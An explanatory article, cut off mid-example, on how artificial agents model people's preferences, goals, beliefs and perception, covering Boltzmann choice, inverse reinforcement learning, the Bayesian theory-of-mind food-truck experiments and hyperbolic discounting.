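# Modelling people's preferences, goals and perception in human-agent interaction

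## What a model of a person contains and how it is used

Human-agent interaction is the study of how people and artificial agents, such as software assistants and household robots, act together. These agents seldom receive complete instructions, so they have to work out what a person wants, is trying to do, and can see and know, mostly by watching. Researchers build a model of the person for this purpose. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes in part of the record of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other party, such as their next action, current goal or plan.

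The agent then uses the prediction to decide what to do. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that ran alongside a user's email. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. It waited if the probability was low, asked whether the user wanted help if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment if it was high. Its text classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

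Assistants now reach much further into people's affairs, but they still have to choose between asking and acting. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language-model assistant that organises a user's week through their calendar and email. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. If it keeps asking for confirmation, it stops being useful, and if it acts too freely, it does things the user never expected.

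### From the world to an action

Suppose a person is in a kitchen with two cupboards, with coffee in the left one and tea in the right. A model represents her preferences as a reward, a number for how much she values an outcome or an action. Economists call this utility. A goal is a state of the world she is trying to reach, such as holding a cup of coffee. It is a special case of reward that is high in that state and low elsewhere. A percept is what she senses at a given moment, which here may be only two closed doors in poor light. Her belief is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible states of the world, such as 0.9 that the coffee is on the left. Her policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

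These parts form a loop. The state of the world produces a percept, which changes her belief. She uses her belief and her reward to make a plan, and the plan leads to an action that changes the world. An observer sees only the world and the action. If someone swapped the tins overnight, she walks left and finds tea, and an agent whose model doesn't include beliefs will wrongly conclude that she wanted tea.

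The rewards in a model of a person can change from one hour to the next. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) let the value of a goal depend on the state of the house and on a hidden condition of the user, such as hunger or fatigue, so a cooked meal is worth more when the user is hungry.

The usual mathematical form for the planning step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards. The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the value of whatever it leads to:

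Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from s′ onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. V in one state depends on Q in the next, so solving an MDP means finding values that are consistent across all states.

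In an MDP the decision maker sees the state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only clues about the state and acts on a belief that it revises with each new clue. A person in front of closed cupboards is in this position, and so is any assistant, because it cannot directly see what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, treats the assistant's problem as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the person's goal and the person's actions are the clues. The assistant then picks the actions that minimise the overall cost. A later journal article with the same title, by Fern and colleagues, proves that finding the best action in such a problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic outcome. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems, so working systems approximate.

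### Forward and inverse models

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two uses of a model of a person. A forward model predicts what a person will do from assumptions about their beliefs, goals and desires. An inverse model infers the beliefs, goals and desires that could explain what the person did. An agent needs forward models to anticipate people and inverse models to help them, because people's needs differ and change.

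Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(goal) is the probability the agent assigned to the goal before observing the person's actions. P(action | goal) is the probability of the observed action if the person has that goal, which the forward model supplies. The agent runs the forward model once for each candidate goal, multiplies each result by the prior, P(goal), and rescales the products so that they sum to one. When the unknown is a whole reward function, this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). When the unknown is a belief and a desire together, the agent runs the forward model for every combination of the two.

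People make this kind of inference about one another all the time, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Ho and Griffiths describe it as inferring hidden causes from limited observations of behaviour. In the experiments they review, even infants consider how much effort an action takes when they judge what someone wants.

Any error in the forward model passes into the inverse model. In the simplest forward model, people always choose the best action, so a single step to the right in the kitchen would rule out coffee permanently. Real people slip, get distracted and change their minds. Ho and Griffiths recount that, from the 1970s on, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented systematic departures from rational choice. An assistant's forward model therefore has to give some probability to actions other than the best one. Albrecht and Stone recommend the same for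 models of other agents in general, because assuming deterministic choice, though it makes learning and planning easier, does not allow for mistakes.

### Boltzmann choice

The most common way to leave that room is Boltzmann choice, also known as the softmax or logit rule. The person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

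The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of the best action approaches 1. Action a is exp(β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))) times as likely as action b, so for a given β their relative probability depends only on the difference between their values.

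Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the two derivations side by side. (They write β for the discount factor and σ for the amount of noise, so the β used here is their 1/σ.)

In the economists' random utility model, a person values each action at Q plus a shock, a passing taste or circumstance that she knows about and the observer does not, and she always takes the action with the highest total. Her choice is not random to her, but the observer cannot see the shocks and so can only assign probabilities to her actions. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, those probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. Daniel McFadden showed this for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended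 it to sequences of choices in 1987.

The computer scientists began with demonstrations. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum causal entropy IRL in 2010. Their method describes behaviour by features, such as the distance travelled, and looks for a policy that on average accumulates the same features as the demonstrator. Many policies do this, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because it adds the fewest assumptions to the data. Solving this problem with Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for maximising something under constraints, gives the Boltzmann formula again, and the multipliers are the weights of the features in the reward.

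For the two to match over a sequence of choices, the value of a future state has to allow for later randomness as well. Both literatures do this by replacing the maximum over actions with a smoothed version of it:

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

With this "soft" value, random utility and maximum causal entropy give the same choice probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir's earlier Bayesian IRL (2007) instead puts ordinary values into the Boltzmann formula, which amounts to treating the randomness as error in the person's optimisation.

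The derivations give the same probabilities but explain a person's choices differently. Suppose the person who normally drinks coffee steps right, toward the tea. Under the random-utility interpretation, she wanted tea today, so the agent should fetch tea. If the step was a mistake, the agent should fetch coffee. The formula assigns her step the same probability either way. This is a small instance of the general problem that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors.

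A Boltzmann policy can also be justified by limited effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on work by Ortega and Braun in which a decision maker starts out indifferent between actions and has limited energy to find out which are good. The paper notes that the best policy under this limit is a Boltzmann policy, with β as the energy budget.

However, the formula's predictions, and therefore the agent's inferences, are known to depend on how the modeller divides up the options. Suppose a person values going left at 2 and going right at 1, with β = 1. The formula gives her a 0.73 probability of going left. If we add a second path to the left, identical to the first, the formula counts it as a separate option and the total probability of going left rises to 0.84, although nothing about her or the cupboards has changed.

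### Coffee or tea

In the kitchen example, a person who wants coffee values a step to the left at 2 and a step to the right at 1. For a person who wants tea, these values are reversed. The agent initially treats the two goals as equally likely and assumes β = 1.

The person takes one step to the left. Someone who wants coffee does this with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 0.73, and someone who wants tea does it with probability 0.27. With even priors, Bayes' rule gives coffee a probability of 0.73. If the person's second step is independent of the first given the drink they want, the odds multiply, so another step left raises the probability of coffee to 0.88 and a step right returns it to 0.5.

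An agent that assumes β = 3 draws a stronger conclusion from the same behaviour. It expects a person who wants coffee to go left 95 per cent of the time, so one step to the left gives coffee a probability of 0.95. In general, after n more steps to the left than to the right, the probability of coffee is 1 / (1 + exp(−nβ)), so one step at β = 3 is as much evidence as three steps at β = 1.

The agent can now either fetch a drink or ask the person first. Fetching the right drink is worth 10 and fetching the wrong one is worth −10. Asking first always leads to the right drink but interrupts the person, so it is worth 8. If p is the probability that the person wants coffee, fetching coffee is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average.

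| Assumed β | Steps to the left | Probability of coffee | Value of fetching coffee | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 8 | Ask |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 7.6 | 8 | Ask |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 9.1 | 8 | Fetch coffee |

After a single step, then, whether the agent asks or acts depends only on the assumed β. Asking and acting are equally good at p = 0.9. Horvitz derived a similar threshold, p*, for the choice between acting and doing nothing. Plotted against the probability of the goal, the expected values of the two options are lines that cross at p*, and acting is better above that point. Worse mistakes raise the threshold.

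The agent could also wait. With β = 1, watching one more step doesn't help, because asking will still be the best choice whichever way that step goes. Watching two more steps could help, because there is a 0.41 chance that both go left, which would raise the probability of coffee to 0.95 and make fetching the better choice. Watching two more steps, then fetching if both go left and asking otherwise, is worth about 8.4 before any penalty for delay, so it beats asking at once only if that penalty is less than about 0.4.

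The same trade-off arises in *MindZero* (2026), where a helper watches a simulated person assemble two coloured blocks in a grid world. If the helper infers the person's goal late, it has little left to help with, but if it infers early, it may go after the wrong blocks and have to turn back. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) is more reserved. It keeps quiet even when it detects that someone holds a false belief, and steps in only once that belief, or a goal the person has not voiced, blocks the task.

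According to *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), clarification matters most when the plausible readings of a person's goal lead to substantially different actions. If a person might want either tea or coffee, for example, an agent in the kitchen can put the kettle on without knowing which, because both need hot water.

### Where β comes from

In the kitchen example, an agent that overestimates the person's reliability, β, loses about three times as much as one that underestimates it. Suppose the true β is 1 and the agent assumes 3. It fetches coffee after one step, expecting 9.1, but gets 4.6 on average, which is 3.4 less than it would have got by asking. If the true β is 3 and the agent assumes 1, it asks and gets 8, which is 1.1 less than the 9.1 it could have had.

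Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that the same asymmetry holds in general. They proved that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best explanations of the data whatever β the agent assumes. If the person does err, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a coffee drinker steps right by mistake, an agent that assumes β = 1 gives that step a probability of 0.27, while one that assumes β = 3 gives it 0.05, so the second agent comes close to rejecting the true reward after one mistake. A higher assumed β also makes the agent more confident in whatever it concludes. They recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of β.

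They also tested whether measuring β helps. Simulated people gave feedback about rewards in a grid of coloured cells. For each one, the agent first saw responses to four known rewards, fitted β to them, and then used that β to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the default of β = 1 and about as well as the true value. Fitting β also helped with people who were short-sighted rather than noisy, but made no difference with people who were too optimistic about outcomes.

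A study with seven real users had similar results. Fitting β improved what the agent learned from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made hard to give. It did not worsen what the agent learned from simple comparisons, where the users made few errors anyway. The sample was small, and the procedure relies on people faithfully pursuing a reward that the experimenter gives them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge will be difficult in many settings.

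Some such calibration is hard to avoid because β and the reward always appear multiplied together, so halving β and doubling every reward leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements, often choices between two outputs of a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that these data do not determine β without a known reward to calibrate against. The common form of RLHF sets β to 1. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard approaches still treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. That paper proposes varying β so that comparisons in which a bias probably swayed the person carry less weight.

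Adjusting β cannot fix a model that assumes the wrong kind of error. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared reward inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps she looks ahead. The Boltzmann model assumes she saw both, so it infers that she cares little for the larger one.

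### Predicting behaviour and representing its causes

An agent can predict a person's behaviour without modelling their rewards, beliefs or planning. It could record that the person steps left at eight every morning and expect the same tomorrow. A model that includes rewards, beliefs and a planning step also represents what causes the behaviour. As long as nothing in the kitchen changes, the two models may predict equally well, and the simpler one is easier to build.

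With enough data, the purely predictive kind of model can even be more accurate. Ho and Griffiths describe a series of studies in which people chose between pairs of gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. On a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network outperformed every existing theory, although a mixture of classic theories matched it and needed less data to perform well. All of these studies tested the models on more gambles of the same sort.

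The causes of behaviour matter when a situation is new. If someone moves the coffee to the right-hand cupboard and tells the person, a model based on the record of her mornings still predicts a step to the left, while a model that includes her goal and her belief predicts a step to the right. Economists make this distinction between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which recover the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has hardly varied it, so the record contains almost no evidence of how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens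 better off and bring in more revenue.

This only works if the estimated preferences are correct, which a good fit does not guarantee. Rawat and Rust show that quite different reward functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly but predict different behaviour once the environment changes.

An agent that helps by imitating a person can only do what the person was about to do anyway, and once it has done so, the person does something else. Patel and Chernova tested two existing household robot systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which predict which objects a user will move next and then move them. On fixed recordings of household routines, both scored above 0.6 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. In a simulation where a language model played the user and could accept what the robot did, undo it, or move the object somewhere else, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002 respectively.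 SLaTe-PRO saved the user about 2 per cent of their actions, while STREAK created so much extra work that its net saving was −160 per cent.

Their own system, GAP, groups a user's past actions into goals such as making a cereal breakfast, learns the usual steps towards each, and infers which goal the user is pursuing. It saved 18 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a robot that knew the user's future moves. If the user carries out a step differently, the goal stays the same and GAP can still help with the rest. The comparison involved no real people, and it does not show how much of the gain comes from representing goals, because GAP also tracks which placements the user rejects.

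The kind of help that is useful also depends on why a person acted. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user who acts on a belief built from fading memories. The assistant can suggest an action, which the user follows only when unsure what to do, or remind the user of a fact, which refreshes the memory and so corrects the belief behind every later choice. Someone who opens the tea cupboard may have forgotten where the coffee is and need a reminder, or she may want tea and need no help. To tell these cases apart, an agent has to estimate what she wants and what she believes at the same time.

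## The food-truck experiment on wants, beliefs and perception

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model called Bayesian theory of mind of how people infer someone's wants and beliefs together. They tested it with short animations in which a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus.

Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. There are only two parking spots, and one may stay empty. As the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

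Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also thought that, at the start, he believed the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. That truck had not come to campus that day, so the observers explained his walk by a truck that never appeared on the screen and a false belief about where it was. Under the rule that people want whatever they walk towards, his favourite would have been Lebanese or Korean.

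### Perception, belief and planning

The model treats the student's search for lunch as a POMDP. The observer sees the campus and the student's path, and has to infer the reward he attaches to each truck and his beliefs about the far spot.

The first part of the model is perception. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, which the model works out as an isovist, the region of the map visible from a given point when looking in every direction. The second part is a Bayesian update of his belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, an earlier version of the work, wrote it as

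bₜ(y) ∝ P(oₜ | xₜ, y) × bₜ₋₁(y)

Here y is a possible arrangement of the trucks, x is the student's position, o is his percept and b(y) is the probability he gives to that arrangement. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to sum to one.

The third part is planning. Eating at each truck brings a different reward, every step subtracts a small fixed amount, and the student picks his actions by Boltzmann choice. He looks behind the building when the chance of a better lunch is worth the extra steps, so the model includes no separate desire for information.

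For a single percept and a single action, the observer's inference is

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the student's desires (his rewards for the three trucks), O his percept and S the situation. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after the percept. The full model repeats the calculation along the whole path.

The last factor, P(B₀, D, S), is the prior. It is roughly uniform over the student's possible desires and initial beliefs, so it does not favour the Mexican truck. P(O | S) gives the probability of each percept. Until the student rounds the building, his view is the same whatever is in the far spot, so his belief about it can be false. After that he sees the Lebanese truck. P(B₁ | O, B₀) describes how he updates his beliefs from what he sees. He keeps his initial belief about the far spot until he can see it, and then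 he knows what is there.

The term P(A | B₁, D) best distinguishes the explanations. Walking past the Korean truck is improbable unless he prefers another truck and thinks it may be in the far spot. At this stage he could want Lebanese or Mexican food. Turning back after seeing the Lebanese truck is improbable if he prefers it to the Korean one, so the remaining explanation is that he was hoping for the Mexican truck.

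### How much a detour reveals

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how beliefs and desires trade off. Suppose the Korean truck is 3 steps from the office, the corner is 5 steps further on, and the far spot is 5 steps beyond the corner. Each step costs 1. Korean food is worth 40 to the student and Lebanese food 20. If he walks to the corner, he takes 10 more steps than if he had gone straight to the Korean truck, whether he then goes on or turns back. The walk is therefore worthwhile if

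(probability of Mexican) × (value of Mexican − 40) ≥ 10

Suppose also that he always makes the better choice, and that before he moves, the observer thinks he is equally likely to assign any probability from 0 to 1 to the Mexican truck being there.

| Value of Mexican food to him | Lowest belief that justifies the walk | Observer's average estimate of his belief after the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
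| 80 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

If the three values are equally likely at the start, the walk raises the observer's average estimate of his belief from 0.50 to 0.64, and the probability that Mexican food is worth 100 to him from 0.33 to 0.40. If a friend then mentions that he adores Mexican food, the estimate of his belief falls to 0.58, because someone that keen would go and look even if he thought the chance was small. The inference is joint in the sense that what the observer learns about the desire changes the estimate of the belief, and vice versa.

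The 2011 paper gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. The second explanation becomes more plausible if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may be heading for the drop box.

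### The two experiments

Experiment 1 used 78 scenarios, which differed in the shape of the building, the student's starting point, his path and whether there was a truck in the far spot. Some animations stopped as soon as he could see that spot. Sixteen people from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. The analysis covers 73 of the scenarios.

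In Experiment 2, the observers could not see the food and had to work out where three carts were from the path of someone who could see them. The carts sold Afghan, Burmese and Colombian food and stood in the north, west and east of the map in an unknown order. The observers knew that the person preferred Afghan to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might each be closed. This makes 24 possible worlds, because the carts could be arranged in six ways and two of them could each be open or closed. The analysis covers 176 people recruited online, who each judged 19 paths.

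On one of these paths, the person looks at the north spot, goes on to the west spot, and then returns to the north. The observers overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan in the west and the Colombian in the east. The person must have seen the Burmese cart first, gone on hoping for Afghan food, found that cart closed and come back. The model reaches the same answer by calculating the path's probability in each of the 24 worlds.

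An artificial agent could use the same reasoning to learn about places it cannot see, such as the inside of a cupboard that someone has just opened and closed. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a very similar calculation for agents that watch one another. Each agent infers another's goal and beliefs together, again assuming Boltzmann choice, while allowing for uncertainty about the state of the world.

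Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The first assumes that the student already knows where every truck is. The second assumes that walking takes no effort. The third leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from motion cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with the observers' average ratings, where 1 means that predictions and ratings rise and fall exactly together. To guard against overfitting, the researchers repeatedly fitted each model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the rest.

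| Model | Desires (Experiment 1) | Beliefs (Experiment 1) | Cart locations (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Free movement | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-belief model fails on beliefs because it assumes the student always knows what is in the far spot. It also cannot explain his walk, since someone who knew that the Lebanese truck was there, and liked it least, would have stopped at the Korean one. The free-movement model fails because it treats walking as effortless. Even a tiny chance of finding the Mexican truck would then justify going to look, so the walk reveals almost nothing about how likely he thought he was to find it.

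The motion-cue model is a stronger alternative to the full model. It predicts the belief ratings in Experiment 1 as well as the full model does, although it needs ten fitted weights. Baker and colleagues object that the cue model's predictions fall into two clusters and cover too narrow a range, which a correlation does not penalise. Even so, these belief ratings are weak evidence that observers reason about mental states. The desire ratings and Experiment 2 are better evidence. In Experiment 2, the cue model had 48 fitted weights and still did much worse than the full model. Its estimate in that experiment is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.83, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the full model.

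The model's high score on desires also comes largely from differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Observers' ratings of desire differed between types but hardly at all within them. After controlling for scenario type, the model's correlation with these ratings is only 0.07. For beliefs it is 0.28, because observers took account of smaller differences in the layout when rating them.

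Beliefs were harder to predict than desires in both the 2011 and the 2017 analyses. The 2011 paper suggests a reason: when a woman reaches for a glass, the movement shows what she wants, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it.

### Changing one's mind

The food-truck model assumes that the student's desires stay the same throughout the walk, but he could have set out for Lebanese food and changed his mind when he got there. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had already found that observers allow for such changes of mind. In their experiments, a dot moved through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and groups of 16 observers judged which one it was trying to reach. Their model assumed that the dot could see the whole maze, so it included goals but not beliefs.

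A model in which the goal could change along the path correlated at 0.97 with the observers' judgements, compared with 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal. In a second experiment, observers saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.57, respectively.

The two models also fitted best at different values of β. In the first experiment, the best value for the fixed-goal model was 0.5, because it treated every change of direction as a mistake. The best value for the model with changing goals was 2.0. A low fitted β can therefore mean that the person is unreliable, or that the model leaves out the reason for what they did.

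A simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96 in the first experiment. Most paths were easy to interpret, and the rule failed mainly where the wall had a gap. If the dot went round the wall although the shortest way to one of the goals was through the gap, observers counted that against that goal for several more steps, but the rule depended only on the latest move. This is a reason to include such cases when testing an agent, since a method that ignores most of the path can score almost as well on average as one that uses it.

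### What the scores measure

The food-truck scores measure how closely the model agrees with human observers. The student is a triangle on a screen whose path the experimenters chose, so there is no real desire or belief to compare the answers with. A correlation of 0.91 shows that the model interprets a path much as people do, but not whether people interpret it correctly.

Baker and colleagues think people often plan efficiently in settings like this one, since walking to food is an ancient and familiar task. If so, observers who expect efficient planning will tend to be right. They add that people may carry the same expectation into areas where others do not plan well, and misjudge them there. An assistant that copied the observers would make the same mistakes.

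The analysis of Experiment 1 leaves out five scenarios in which no combination of desires and beliefs makes the student's route sensible. In these scenarios, which the 2011 paper describes, the student starts to the right of a free-standing building and goes round it to the left, although going right would always have been shorter. Boltzmann choice still gives this route some probability, but only as a mistake. The earlier analysis included trials of this kind, and they produced most of its largest errors. Leaving them out is reasonable when studying how people interpret sensible behaviour. An agent in someone's home cannot ignore such behaviour, because people do take the long way round, and they also fail in more systematic ways, such as giving in to temptation.

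### Making the inference scale

Exact inference of this kind quickly requires too much computation as the problem grows. The 2011 version considered seven possible rewards for each of three trucks, which makes 343 combinations, and had to solve a planning problem for each one. A fourth truck would raise the number to 2,401. Experiment 2 had 24 possible worlds, but five carts in five places, four of which might be closed, would make 1,920. Planning in a POMDP is intractable in general, even for a single set of rewards.

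Baker and colleagues reply that their theory concerns what people infer, and does not require people to consider every combination at once. An observer could start with no view about the student's beliefs, infer his desires from the whole path, and then use them to work out what he had believed. They also point out that approximate methods, which they used themselves, can handle some planning problems with millions of states. Neural networks might learn to make quick approximate inferences.

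This answers the objection about planning, at least for some problems. A researcher still has to write the map, the possible goals and the rules of movement by hand. Much of the work since 2025 uses language models for this instead.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system in which a model that handles text and images reads the instructions and pictures, then writes a small program describing the environment and the person. A separate Bayesian program then infers the person's beliefs and desires. On all 78 food-truck scenarios, LIRAS's answers correlated at 0.80 with the original observers' ratings of belief and 0.75 with their ratings of desire. The correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19 when the language model wrote the same description but also did the inference itself. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, reached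 0.52 and 0.45 when asked directly. Current models are much stronger, so the gap may now be smaller.

LIRAS can also use a new rule described in a sentence. In one of its other tests, a player in a maze collects keys to reach one of several gems. When observers learned that a key could open more than one door, they interpreted the same moves differently, and LIRAS's inferences changed too. Its correlation with their judgements in that version was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for o3, although o3 did about as well as LIRAS in the other versions. LIRAS works only on grids, and someone has to specify rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building.

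*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the structure of the inference as well. Given a question about someone in a story, the language model determines whether the answer depends on a goal, a belief, a percept or some combination, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds another mental state or includes earlier points in the story. It stops when the gain in certainty no longer justifies the extra complexity. This avoids hand-building a model for every situation, but the resulting model can still assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

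In ordinary settings it is also hard to estimate how likely an action is, given a person's goal and belief. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, took these probabilities from a language model with up to 405 billion parameters. They trained a much smaller model on simulated household activity and used the resulting change in its predictions to adjust the large model's predictions. They tested the method on questions about videos in which a simulated person takes about 36 actions while searching an apartment for objects. It answered 81.3 per cent correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, while people scored 93.0 per cent.

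All three methods carry out the Bayesian calculation each time they need an answer. *MindZero*, the source of the block-building helper described earlier, moves this work into training. Its model proposes mental states and receives a reward when they make the user's observed actions likely, so nobody has to label what users thought. This reward has a weakness because, as the table of detours above shows, a strong desire with a weak belief can explain the same walk as a weaker desire with a strong belief.

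### Checking the answers against known beliefs

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network on simulated pedestrians whose desires and beliefs they had set. The pedestrians chose among 24 places, all open, but some wrongly believed that three to five were closed. The network saw ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the current path so far. False beliefs showed only indirectly, for instance when a pedestrian stopped going to a place they used to visit.

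Halfway along a path, the network predicted the correct destination out of 24 in 36 per cent of cases, slightly more often than a Bayesian model that had a good description of how the pedestrians moved (35 per cent). With the whole path visible, the Bayesian model was correct in 93 per cent of cases and the network in 56 per cent.

The network was much worse at finding false beliefs. Its F1 score for them was 0.33, while always guessing that the pedestrian thinks everything is open would score 0. The score reached 0.40 earlier in training, then fell as the network got better at predicting destinations. Doering and colleagues also trained a version without the part that estimates beliefs, and its destination accuracy was within one percentage point of the full network's. Good predictions of where people will go are therefore no evidence that an agent has understood their beliefs.

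False beliefs were rare in these simulations, which made them hard for the network to learn. It did better when the researchers made them more common. Its training also relied on the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which records of real people's movements don't include. Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence instead, such as commuters who change their route only after a disruption is announced.

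## Temptation and false beliefs as sources of misread preferences

The student in the food-truck experiment may be wrong about where the trucks are, but he plans sensibly given what he believes. People also make plans and then abandon them. If someone smokes every day but wishes she didn't, an observer may take her smoking as evidence that she likes it. A model could predict almost perfectly when she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the smoker to argue that models should represent such failures explicitly instead of treating them as random error. Their model infers what a person wants while allowing for both false beliefs and temptation.

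### Alice and Beth

The examples take place on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The near branch is slightly closer to the starting point, and the far branch is on the shortest route to the café. Alice sets off along that route but stops at the far branch and eats there. Her walk is inefficient whichever food she wanted, because she didn't reach the café and the other donut branch was closer. Beth has similar preferences, but she takes a longer route that avoids the far branch and eats at the café.

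Both walks make sense if people discount the future hyperbolically. In the MDP formula given earlier, each further step multiplies a reward by the same factor γ, so a person who prefers the later of two rewards today will still prefer it tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

1/(1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply its value falls with delay. Suppose that k = 1 and each step is a day. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she would rather wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. (With k = 1, the two payments are equally attractive when the smaller one is nine days away.) With a constant γ of 0.9 she would choose the $100 in both cases, and with 0.95 she would choose the $110 in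 both.

What she does also depends on whether she expects to change her mind. A naive person assumes that her future self will rank the options as she ranks them now. A sophisticated person correctly predicts how she will rank them when the time comes. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward, written r earlier, and d is how far in the future the action lies. The average is over the possible next states s′ and next actions a′. The two kinds of person differ only in how they predict a′. The naive person predicts her next action using a delay of d + 1, as it looks from the present. The sophisticated person uses a delay of 0, because the action will be immediate when she takes it. When either person acts, the delay is 0 and she picks an action by Boltzmann choice.

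An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the two walks. It sets k = 1 and ignores the effort of walking. A donut gives a utility of 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, when the regret sets in. The café gives 3 on arrival and 3 one step later. The near branch is 3 steps from the start, the far branch is 4 and the café is 6.

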